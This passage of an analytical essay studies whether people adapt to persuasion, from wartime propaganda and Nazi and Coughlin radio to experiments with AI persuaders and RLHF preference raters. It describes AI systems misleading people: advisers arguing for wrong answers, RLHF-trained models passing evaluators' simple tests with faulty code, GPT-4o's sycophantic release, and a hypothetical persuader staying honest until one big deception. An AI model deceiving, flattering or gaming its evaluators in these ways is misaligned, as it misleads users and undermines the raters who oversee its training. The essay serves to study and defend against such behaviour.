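Reports of the Nazi murder of the Jews reached people who remembered the corpse factory story. In August 1943, the British official Victor Cavendish-Bentinck compared accounts of gas chambers with that story. A year later, after Soviet troops had captured the Majdanek camp, the American Protestant magazine *The Christian Century* still doubted the news, calling the parallel with the corpse factory "too striking to be overlooked". Some reports also said that the Germans were making commercial use of their victims' bodies, which made the resemblance closer.

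Distrust left over from the first war was only one cause of this disbelief. Many people could not imagine a crime on such a scale, and antisemitism made others less willing to listen. Nobody can say how many more people would have believed the reports if British newspapers had never printed the corpse-factory story, or whether their belief would have saved any lives.

Still, the case shows how much harm a well-learned lesson can do. The credit-card holders' caution had almost vanished after a year, but this distrust was still influencing people 27 years after the original lie, in a different war and about a different crime. People had learned what a false atrocity story looked like, but not how to check one. The harm fell mostly on people who later tried to tell the truth, rather than on those who spread the lie in 1917.

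### What radio did to votes

Historians usually have to judge propaganda's effects from memoirs and newspapers, but economists have estimated how some radio broadcasts affected elections. In Germany, two changes of control made this possible. In 1929, the elected government introduced political news that favoured its own side and gave the Nazis no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, the same stations began to broadcast Nazi propaganda. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared election results in places with and without good reception before and after each change.

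"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The Nazis were also arresting and attacking their opponents by then, and radio accounted for only about a quarter of their gain since the previous election. Their propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, claimed that they could not have taken power without radio, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

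Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews and the number of antisemitic letters people sent to a Nazi newspaper in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced both where antisemitism had historically been low. This resistance probably came from what people already believed, as Mercier's account of vigilance would predict, and not from learning about radio propaganda. It also did little to stop the regime. By the summer of 1933, the Nazis had banned every other party and closed all the independent newspapers, so no institution could answer the broadcasts.

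Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the United States, attracted about 30 million weekly radio listeners. He had supported President Roosevelt in 1933 but was attacking him fiercely by the 1936 election. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) measured the effect of his broadcasts by comparing similar counties that were equally far from a transmitter but differed in reception because hills blocked the signal. Where Coughlin's signal was stronger by one standard deviation, Roosevelt's share of the vote was about 2.4 percentage points lower. Stations that didn't carry Coughlin's programme had no such effect.

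In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang says that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Studies of other news media typically find rates of 6 to 20%. Counties with higher literacy were less affected, which may mean that education helps people resist persuasion, or that people there had other sources of news.

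Radio companies reacted before listeners showed any clear sign of resistance. CBS began carrying Coughlin nationally in 1930 but dropped him a year later, after he refused to tone down his attacks on bankers and other elites. He then bought time from individual stations and built his own network. In 1939, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis published a critical analysis of his speeches as a book, which sold about 30,000 copies, or one for every thousand listeners. Late that year, the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code against discussing controversial subjects in paid programmes. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and he left the air in 1940.

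Coughlin's influence outlasted his programme. Wang finds that Roosevelt's vote share was about three percentage points lower in places with a stronger signal in both 1940 and 1944, so the effect had not weakened since 1936. The AI conversations described earlier, by contrast, lost most of their effect within ten months. The difference may be that Coughlin's listeners had heard him every Sunday for years, and many probably had friends who agreed with him. Removing a persuader can therefore protect people who have not yet heard the message, but may do little for those who have.

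### How much the delays reveal

Earlier societies usually took years or decades to act:

| Tactic | In use from | Early resistance | Institution's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent-medicine advertising | 1810 or earlier | Press attacks by 1905 | US law, 1906 | At least 96 years |
| War atrocity stories | 1914 | Soldiers' disbelief during the war | Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1937 | 23 years |
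| Coughlin's political broadcasts | About 1930 | CBS dropped him, 1931 | Broadcasters' code, 1939 | About 9 years |
| Nazi radio | 1933 | Backfired in some places | None within Germany | None before the regime fell |

The delays in the first three rows get shorter over time, but this isn't good evidence that societies became faster at adapting. The first delay is counted from 1810 only because Troesken's figures begin there. The delays depend just as much on which response is counted. If only the requirement that drugs work counted, the first delay would be 152 years or more. The code that silenced Coughlin also came from a few broadcasters, who could act without waiting for his listeners to change their minds.

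Historians also know mostly about the tactics that caused a scandal. People had little reason to write about a trick they saw through within a week, and they could not write about one they never saw through. The surviving episodes therefore leave out both the fastest adaptation and the complete failures, so the average time audiences took to adapt in them could be too long or too short.

Even the good estimates for radio measure how much broadcasts changed votes, not whether the same tactic became weaker as listeners got used to it. To measure that, someone would have had to test similar broadcasts on similar people year after year. The atrocity stories come closest to showing that the public learned, but the evidence is what a few soldiers, officials and editors wrote.

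The older persuaders also gave people much more time to adapt. Coughlin used much the same format for over a decade, and after the 1906 law the sellers of patent medicines seem to have needed about four years to disguise their advertisements as recipes. Suppose persuaders found an important new tactic every ten years and people took 23 years to learn to resist each one. People would then face about 2.3 working tactics at a time. If an automated search found one every month and people learned no faster, they would face 276. To get back to 2.3, they would have to learn to resist each tactic in about ten weeks.

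The closest precedent for a quick response came after the radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*. The head of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, soon got the radio networks to agree informally not to use fictional news flashes again. He had to persuade only a few companies, and the tactic had fooled hardly anyone.

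## Do people learn to resist an AI persuader they meet repeatedly?

Coughlin's listeners heard him every week for years, but nobody measured whether he became less convincing to them. AI persuaders are easier to study, because researchers can give hundreds of people the same adviser several times and record how often they follow its advice. Two teams have done this, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people grew more resistant even though nobody told them when the AI was wrong, while in the other they learned only if they were given the answers.

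### Ten questions with one persuader

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 Americans a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone. The others discussed each question in a short online chat with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, or another participant. The chat partners had to argue for the right answer on about half the questions, chosen at random, and for the wrong answer on the rest. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

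Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Someone who ignored the persuader would have chosen the answer it argued for about 50% of the time, because half of the arguments were for the right answer. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%).

Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its success rate fell by about one point with each further question, while theirs hardly changed. Most of the decline came from wrong answers, which people accepted 1.6 points less often with each question. Acceptance of right answers fell by less than half a point per question, which could easily be chance. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 showed much the same pattern.

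The decline is proportionally larger after subtracting the errors people make without Claude. People who took the quiz alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. The trend implies that Claude raised this to about 53% on the first question but only to about 39% on the tenth. If so, the effect of its false arguments fell by more than half within half an hour.

Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so their explanations for the decline are tentative. People seem to have become more suspicious after catching Claude in an error. Once someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. Human persuaders' success barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after), though it should also have fallen if the gap came from some people being naturally stubborn rather than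 from learning.

People may also have tired of Claude's style. Another AI model counted each persuader's repetitive phrases and kinds of argument, and found 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for humans. If boredom were the whole explanation, Claude's arguments for right answers should have become less persuasive too, although their effect had less room to fall because many people already knew the answer. General distrust of AI is a less likely cause, because about half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and they did not become significantly more resistant to wrong answers.

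### Five conversations, with and without the answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people need ground-truth feedback. In each of four experiments, participants first answered a set of questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The first four conversations gave the adviser a good or bad record, and the fifth measured how much influence it still had.

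The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison. The adviser, GPT-4.5, was either right in all four early conversations or wrong in all four. About half of the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure of, with an average confidence of 95%. Some students received only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

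| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

After four conversations with feedback, students resisted the bad adviser far more than the good one. Without feedback, the bad adviser did slightly better than the good one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The hints had less influence overall but followed a similar pattern. Students may therefore have been learning how reliable a source was, as they might with a thermometer, rather than building a relationship with the adviser.

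Feedback protected students from an adviser that always misled them, but it made them easier to mislead if the adviser had been right until then. After the good adviser had been right four times, it gave wrong advice, and 67% of students with feedback gave up a correct answer to follow it. Only 38% did so without feedback.

In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the student was unsure of. With feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 61% of students, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%.

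The students who saw the bad adviser's mistakes rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, even though most of them had just followed its advice. Like the children who understand advertising but still want the cereal, they did not always act on what they knew. They also thought the adviser was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as deliberately deceiving them, and someone who thinks an adviser is merely bad at physics has little reason to distrust it about money.

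The fourth experiment used adults recruited online, gave everyone feedback and added human advisers. In the first conversation, GPT-5 changed people's minds 83% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. GPT-5's rate was already so high that a good record could hardly raise it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting AI and lose that trust when they see it fail.

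### Why one group learned without being told

The people who took the quiz with Claude saw the correct answers only at the end, so during the quiz they had no more feedback than the students who never saw the answers. But they needed it less, because they knew more. People working alone got 70% of the quiz questions right, and on 12 of the 54 questions more than 90% of them answered correctly. One of these questions asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong, and almost anyone would have noticed that a persuader arguing for Lassie was misleading them.

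The students had no such advantage. Their first answers were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Across the four experiments, participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

Suppose an adviser who is right half the time contradicts someone. If that person is right 70% of the time, the adviser has a 70% chance of being wrong, so the disagreement is a useful warning. If the person is right only 50% of the time, the person learns nothing about the adviser from the disagreement.

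Jones and colleagues removed even more of this information. They chose the first four questions so that each student had confidently got two right and two wrong. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. Without the answers, students could tell the two apart only by the quality of their arguments.

Students did notice some bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, students who got no feedback changed their minds 81% of the time when the adviser was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But rejecting its false claims didn't make them trust it less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

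The experiment may also have been too small to detect slow learning. If students had learned as fast as the quiz takers (1.6 points per question), they would have followed the bad adviser only about six points less often by the fifth conversation. Only 97 students had conversations without feedback, so chance alone could easily have produced a ten-point difference. The results rule out learning as fast without feedback as with it, but they are compatible with the slower learning that Liu and colleagues found. The quiz takers also had twice as many chances to learn and, unlike the students, could earn money for being right.

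The two results are therefore compatible. People learn from errors they can recognise, either because they already know the answer or because someone tells them. This is a problem for everyday use of AI, since people often ask about things they don't know. It also makes the change that Wen and colleagues found more serious, because if training moves errors to places where people don't look, people lose the evidence they need to become suspicious.

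### Forty explanations and four weeks of conversations

People's own knowledge also affected how much they trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong but came with explanations written to sound convincing. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. On easy questions, they rated wrong answers 3.7 on average and right answers 5.0. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

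People's trust changed little with repeated exposure, falling from an average of 4.9 at the start to 4.5 at the end. The fitted trend accounts for only about half of this fall. Whether an explanation was misleading had almost no effect on how much people trusted the next one. Everyone saw the same mix of right and wrong answers, so the decline may have come from boredom rather than learning.

The study also reports that trust fell from 4.1 to about 2.0 as the number of misleading explanations people had detected in a row rose from one to ten. The drop may not reflect learning, because the researchers counted an explanation as detected whenever someone gave it a low trust rating. Someone who gave every explanation a low rating would have a long run of detections followed by another low rating, without having learned anything.

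Half an hour or an hour may be too short for some kinds of learning. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italian adults talked with one of four language models once a week for four weeks. They discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

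People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Their reports of how much their opinions had changed varied more, and people who trusted AI more tended to report more change. This stability fits Mercier's view that people are hard to persuade about things they already have opinions on. But it is not evidence that they learned to resist, because their convictions were already strong after the first conversation. Early in each conversation, the software offered ready-made replies that challenged the AI, such as asking whether it was sure, which may have made people more sceptical than they would have been at home.

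Talk2AI also had no comparison group that went four weeks without talking to an AI. It included only people who completed all four conversations, so it would have missed anyone who grew tired of the AI and left, as readers may have left Upworthy. Participants were discussing their views, so they had no list of correct answers that might have shown them when the AI had misled them.

### A game to play before meeting the persuader

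If people start out too trusting and miss most errors, teaching them in advance may work better than waiting for them to learn from experience. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this with LLMimic, a game in which the player takes the role of a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and pick the response that a reward model would score higher. They also see how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

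The researchers had 274 American adults either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then met one AI persuader, which asked for a charity donation, tried to get money without naming a particular cause, or recommended hotels, some of which it labeled "Featured". The players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the video watchers'. If half of the video watchers gave in, about 37% of the players would. The estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of 4% to 65%.

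Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the game probably did more than make people suspicious of AI in general. The experiment also offers weak evidence that the effect carries over to new situations, because players practised writing messages about losing weight but then met persuaders with quite different aims. However, players were less likely to give to charity, and turning down a good cause isn't necessarily resisting an exploit. Everyone met the persuader once, soon after the game, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or grows with further encounters.

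### Opponents that did not learn

In all of these experiments, nobody retrained the persuader as people learned or searched for a new tactic when an old one began to fail. Claude could refer back to earlier questions, but it was the same model with the same general instructions on the tenth question as on the first. The results therefore help estimate how long people take to learn to resist a persuader that stays the same (*L*), but they don't show whether people would keep up with one that changes in response.

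Even the estimate of *L* is uncertain, because a fixed persuader can become weaker without anyone learning to resist it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers defending a false answer gave up and admitted it was false in about 2% of first conversations and 13% of fifth ones, perhaps because models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Claude also kept the whole quiz in memory, so a similar weakness could explain part of its decline on wrong answers.

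A persuader that learned from its results might instead become more selective about when to deceive. When students received feedback, their chance of giving up a correct answer was 67% if the adviser had been right four times before and 21% if it had always been wrong. A search rewarded for one big sale would probably find the strategy of being honest until the sale. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained similarly repaid investors generously before keeping their money.

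Honesty would benefit the adviser less if every lie earned the same reward. About half of the bad adviser's early attempts to change students' minds succeeded, so an adviser that lied in all five conversations could average about two successes, compared with 0.67 for one that lied only in the last. A search would probably settle on an adviser that keeps lying, which would give people with feedback more chances to learn.

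### How to measure the race

To measure whether people can keep pace with an AI persuader, an experiment could retrain the persuader while people learn to resist it. In one possible design, four groups of 500 people would have weekly ten-minute conversations with the persuader for 12 weeks. Two groups would keep the same members, and the other two would have new members every week. The persuader would argue for right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others, and everyone would see the correct answers afterwards.

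| | Same people every week | New people every week |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed persuader | How fast people learn | Whether anything else changes over time |
| Persuader retrained every week | Who is winning the race | How fast the search improves |

The retrained persuader would learn from its conversations with the returning group, so it could respond to their growing resistance. If it persuaded them of wrong answers less and less often, people would be adapting faster than the search, and if its success rose, the reverse would be true. Its success with new people would show how strong its tactics were against someone who had not had a chance to learn.

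The design could also measure carry-over. Suppose that by the last week the fixed persuader misleads 60% of new people but only 40% of returning ones, a 20-point reduction from learning, while the retrained persuader misleads 75% of new people. People who had met only the fixed persuader would then have one conversation with the retrained one. It would mislead about 55% of them if their resistance carried over completely, and about 75% if none carried over. A result of 65% would suggest a carry-over (*c*) of about half.

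The researchers would also have to check how often people accepted right answers. Otherwise, a group that had learned to reject everything would seem to be good at resisting the persuader. To find out how much of the learning depends on feedback, they could repeat the experiment without showing people the correct answers.

The 24,000 weekly conversations would cost about $80,000, not counting computing, based on the roughly $3.33 per ten-minute conversation implied by Barnes's estimate. In any one week, two groups of 500 people would rarely differ by more than about six points by chance. Repeating the experiment with daily and monthly retraining would show how fast a search has to be before people start to fall behind.

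## Do preference raters see enough to adapt?

The people whose judgements train AI models have less chance to learn than the students and quiz takers in those experiments. Raters usually see answers from several unnamed models, so they can't become familiar with any one of them. They rarely find out which answers were right, and they never see most of what the trained model writes.

### What happens to a rater's choice

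Suppose Maria rates answers for an AI developer. She compares two replies to a question about mixing painkillers and prefers the one that cites three studies, without noticing that one of the studies doesn't exist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes what typically happens next. Two other people judge the same pair, and the developer discards it if fewer than 70% of the raters agree. The developer uses the remaining 100,000 to 500,000 pairs to train the reward model, which then scores the main model's answers. If other raters also like answers with invented studies, the main model will learn to invent more.

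Maria could learn about this tactic at several points. She could read about it in her instructions before she starts, or she could discover an invented study during a comparison and begin checking for others. Staff who spot-check the trained model could find invented studies in its answers and tell her. The developer could also show her the new model's answers when it retrains the reward model.

Instructions help only against exploits that staff already know about. Comparisons are limited too, though less obviously, because Maria can only choose between the two answers in front of her. If both cite invented studies, she can't vote against the practice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *HelpSteer3-Preference* by pairing answers from different models, 17 in all, and letting raters reject both answers in a pair. But they then removed every pair that any rater had rejected,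 so a reward model trained on the rest could not learn what was wrong with those answers.

### How often a rater meets an exploit

If a developer splits 100,000 comparisons evenly among 200 raters, each rater makes 500. If an exploit appears in 1% of the comparisons, each rater sees it about five times, usually without anyone pointing it out.

Raters in recent public projects had much less experience than this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that 189 people labelled an average of 225 examples each for a dataset called MultiPref, while roughly 1,000 people labelled about 75 each for HelpSteer2. The newer HelpSteer3 project had more than 6,400 raters for 40,476 pairs. Three to five people judged each pair, which works out at only 19 to 32 pairs per rater. The table assumes that raters share the work evenly and that an exploit appears in 1% of what they see:

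| Project | Items per rater | Average encounters | Raters who never meet the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| MultiPref | 225 | 2.3 | 10% |
| HelpSteer2 | 75 | 0.75 | 47% |
| HelpSteer3 | 19–32 | 0.2–0.3 | 73–83% |

The quiz takers who argued with Claude give a rough idea of how much people could learn from so few encounters. Their acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or about 3.2 points per false argument, since about half of the arguments were false. At that rate, five encounters would lower acceptance by 16 points, and the average HelpSteer3 rater's encounters would lower it by less than one point. These estimates are probably too high, because many quiz takers knew the right answers.

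The reward model can learn much more easily from the same comparisons, and can pick up a weakness that no rater could notice in their own choices. Suppose raters choose the answer with the exploit 60% of the time. A rater who sees the exploit five times will choose it about three times, which looks like chance. But if the developer has 1,000 such comparisons, about 600 will favour the exploit, and chance would rarely produce more than about 530.

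Training can then spread the exploit without anyone seeing it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes RLHF on 1.25 million prompts assembled without human annotators, with reward models scoring the answers. With 1,024 answers in each batch, one pass through the prompts takes about 1,220 batches. If an exploit began to earn high scores after 200 batches, it could spread for another thousand before a person read an example. The raters' earlier comparisons may not help either because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model can come to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

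People may not have seen most of the reward model's training data either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 26 million preference pairs. People and language models together labelled about a million of them in the first stage, and software selected the rest without further human supervision.

Developers could afford to show people more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that a human comparison costs $2 to $5. Checking all 1.25 million answers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $6.25 million, but checking 1% of them would cost $25,000 to $62,500. Even a small sample would usually include a common exploit. If 5% of answers contain it, someone who reads 100 has a 99% chance of seeing at least one example. But if that person recognises only one example in ten, the chance of noticing the exploit falls to 39%. Spot checks for common exploits are therefore more likely to fail because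 people don't recognise the exploit than because they don't see it.

### Why raters who learn have little influence

Raters have little time to investigate. At $20 an hour, $2 to $5 pays for 6 to 15 minutes of work, or 2 to 5 minutes each if three raters share it. In HelpSteer3, two answers and the conversation before them averaged about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check facts on the internet and asked for a short written reason, but a rater paid for four minutes would have had no time left to look up three studies.

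Short assignments also waste what raters learn. A rater who first notices an invented study on their twentieth comparison may have only a few comparisons left, and the next rater starts without that experience.

Raters often work separately, too. Wang and colleagues collected independent judgements, which is good statistical practice because it keeps one confident rater from influencing the others, but it also prevents raters from warning each other about a tactic. In the awareness model described earlier, a tactic took almost five times as long to become widely known if nobody talked about it.

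Even when some raters do learn, the developer may discard their votes. Suppose 30% of raters recognise an exploit and vote against it, while the rest prefer it. With three raters per pair, all three will prefer the exploit in 34% of cases (0.7³), and all three will vote against it in 3% (0.3³). A rule that requires 70% agreement keeps only these unanimous pairs, and about 93% of them will favour the exploit, which hides the early signs of learning. Once 70% of raters recognise the exploit, about 93% of the remaining pairs will count against it, so the rule then exaggerates how much raters have learned.

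HelpSteer3 used a milder version of this rule. Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements that agreed most, so if only one of five raters had spotted an exploit, that vote would probably have been discarded. The rule exists because most outliers are presumably mistakes.

Developers also choose raters partly for agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, when training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This probably excluded many careless people, but it would also have counted against someone who saw through an exploit that the researchers liked. Agreement isn't high even after such screening. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives figures of 76% for OpenAI's raters and 63% for Anthropic's, while two people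 choosing at random would agree half the time.

Quality control can even flag learning as error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists changes in a rater's labels over time as a problem, and recommends regular audits and calibration tasks, which test raters on the same standard. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort the data. Tired raters need correcting, but Maria's labels would also change once she started checking citations. An audit that compared her only with her past self would find her less consistent, and the auditor would have to work out whether her old or new labels were right.

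### Evaluators with three minutes per answer

In the best-known experiment on raters and misleading answers, from 2024, Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators better conditions than many raters have. To judge answers to questions about a long text, they hired 45 people, removed those who did badly in a trial, and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. To judge programs, they used ten students with experience of the programming language, who could write and run their own tests.

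As described earlier, people with three to ten minutes per answer still accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. At least 71% of the readers and 90% of the programmers made more errors after the training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being careless.

The programming task shows how a search can exploit evaluators' sensible habit of checking programs with a few simple tests. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 such tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, including one that passed only 27% of the full test set. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written each program, so they had no reason to think their usual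 tests had become less reliable.

An appendix to the study supports the view that the imperfect reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, people often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

Later work has considerably weakened the evidence from this experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code cut the texts so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the texts. Because the main model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

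They repeated one version of the reading experiment with a newer model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they used the newer model with the shortened texts, accuracy hardly improved, but the reward model's scores no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

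The original researchers defended the missing texts as realistic in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, arguing that people short of time can't check a long document either. This reasonably describes some raters' work, but it doesn't explain why the main model should lack the text too. The experiment is still good evidence that people in a hurry accept polished wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces them. The corrected version suggests that training can reward the truth when the judge has enough information to check it.

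### Flattery that did well in tests

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions, rather than those of paid raters, has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The clearest example is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025.

Other evidence besides the A/B test favoured the release. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The new version also did well in most automated tests. But none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

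OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Some testers were worried about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI later admitted that it had been wrong to release the model despite their doubts. So testers can sense that something is wrong without anyone connecting it to an existing guideline.

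The public took about three days to prompt a change after the release began on Thursday, April 24. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It then began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's announcement on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow.

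The number of users probably made a large difference. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If only one in 100,000 had noticed the flattery and complained, OpenAI would have had 5,000 complaints, while an A/B test on 100,000 people would have produced one. Users could also compare responses with each other, which a rater working alone can't do. Someone whose business plan received lavish praise might think the plan deserved it until they saw ChatGPT praise a stranger's terrible plan.

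In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to pay more attention to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. These changes created a lasting check for a problem the public had noticed, but they covered only sycophancy.

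### Correcting the votes instead of the voters

Public chatbot rankings rely on volunteers, who have even less reason than paid raters to check an answer. On the best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena (now Arena), visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, showed that random votes from 10% of users could move two of the three models they examined by five places.

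The ranking's organisers found that voters favoured long, heavily formatted answers. They made no attempt to train the voters, but changed the statistics instead. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which the organisers introduced in August 2024. With length as the only style feature, the formula is

log-odds that A beats B = (*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub>) + *γ* × (*l*<sub>A</sub> − *l*<sub>B</sub>)/(*l*<sub>A</sub> + *l*<sub>B</sub>)

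Here *β* is a model's strength, *l* is the length of its answer, and *γ* is how much voters favour length. Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but B's answers are three times as long. The length term is then −0.5*γ*, so if *γ* is 1, A will win 38% of the votes. The correction attributes A's deficit to length and ranks the two models equally.

Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to joint first place on difficult questions. Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better, for example because they explain their reasoning, in which case the correction penalises real quality.

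LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* analyses votes from April to July 2025 and finds that the influence of style was "fairly stable". This is some of the most direct evidence on whether people who judge AI answers adapt, and it suggests that they did not. But three months is a short time, new voters may have replaced any who learned, and the part of style's influence that reflects real quality shouldn't fade even if voters adapt.

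Developers had a reason to find other things that voters liked. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in the ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a further correction for emojis and emotional tone, after which Meta's version dropped in the ranking. Before the correction, very positive answers had been beating neutral ones 64% of the time.

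Arena's organisers have kept finding new biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 they corrected votes from a new kind of comparison, in which people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had produced the earlier answers in the conversation. Style affected votes differently for AI search tools, so in August 2025 they stopped applying the usual style correction to the search ranking by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

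Statistical correction is quick and doesn't require voters to learn anything. But it works only for features that somebody has thought of and can count, such as words or emojis. An invented study looks the same as a real one in these statistics. The correction also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a reward model on the original votes will still train it to score long answers higher. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena.

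### When raters could keep up

A small expert team can avoid many of the problems that Maria faces. *OSReward* (2026) describes one such team, which judged recordings of AI agents using computers. Six computer science graduate students first tried the software themselves. Three of them then judged each recording separately and wrote their reasons, and any disagreement went to one of three experienced researchers. The work took about 800 hours, or roughly 89 hours per person, so the same people had time to see similar failures repeatedly.

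How a project handles disagreement between raters may matter most here. If each rater has a 30% chance of recognising an exploit, at least one of three will recognise it 66% of the time. A rule that keeps only unanimous votes discards nearly all of these warnings, whereas *OSReward* would pass them to a researcher with a written explanation. One rater's discovery could then become a new guideline for all raters.

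Calibration tasks could also give raters more practice. Suppose a developer puts known exploits into 10% of comparisons and tells raters the right answer afterwards. Someone who makes 75 comparisons would then see seven or eight exploits instead of fewer than one, and would get the ground-truth feedback that the students needed to resist a bad adviser. This would work for known tactics and variations on them, but somebody has to discover a new tactic before the developer can plant it.

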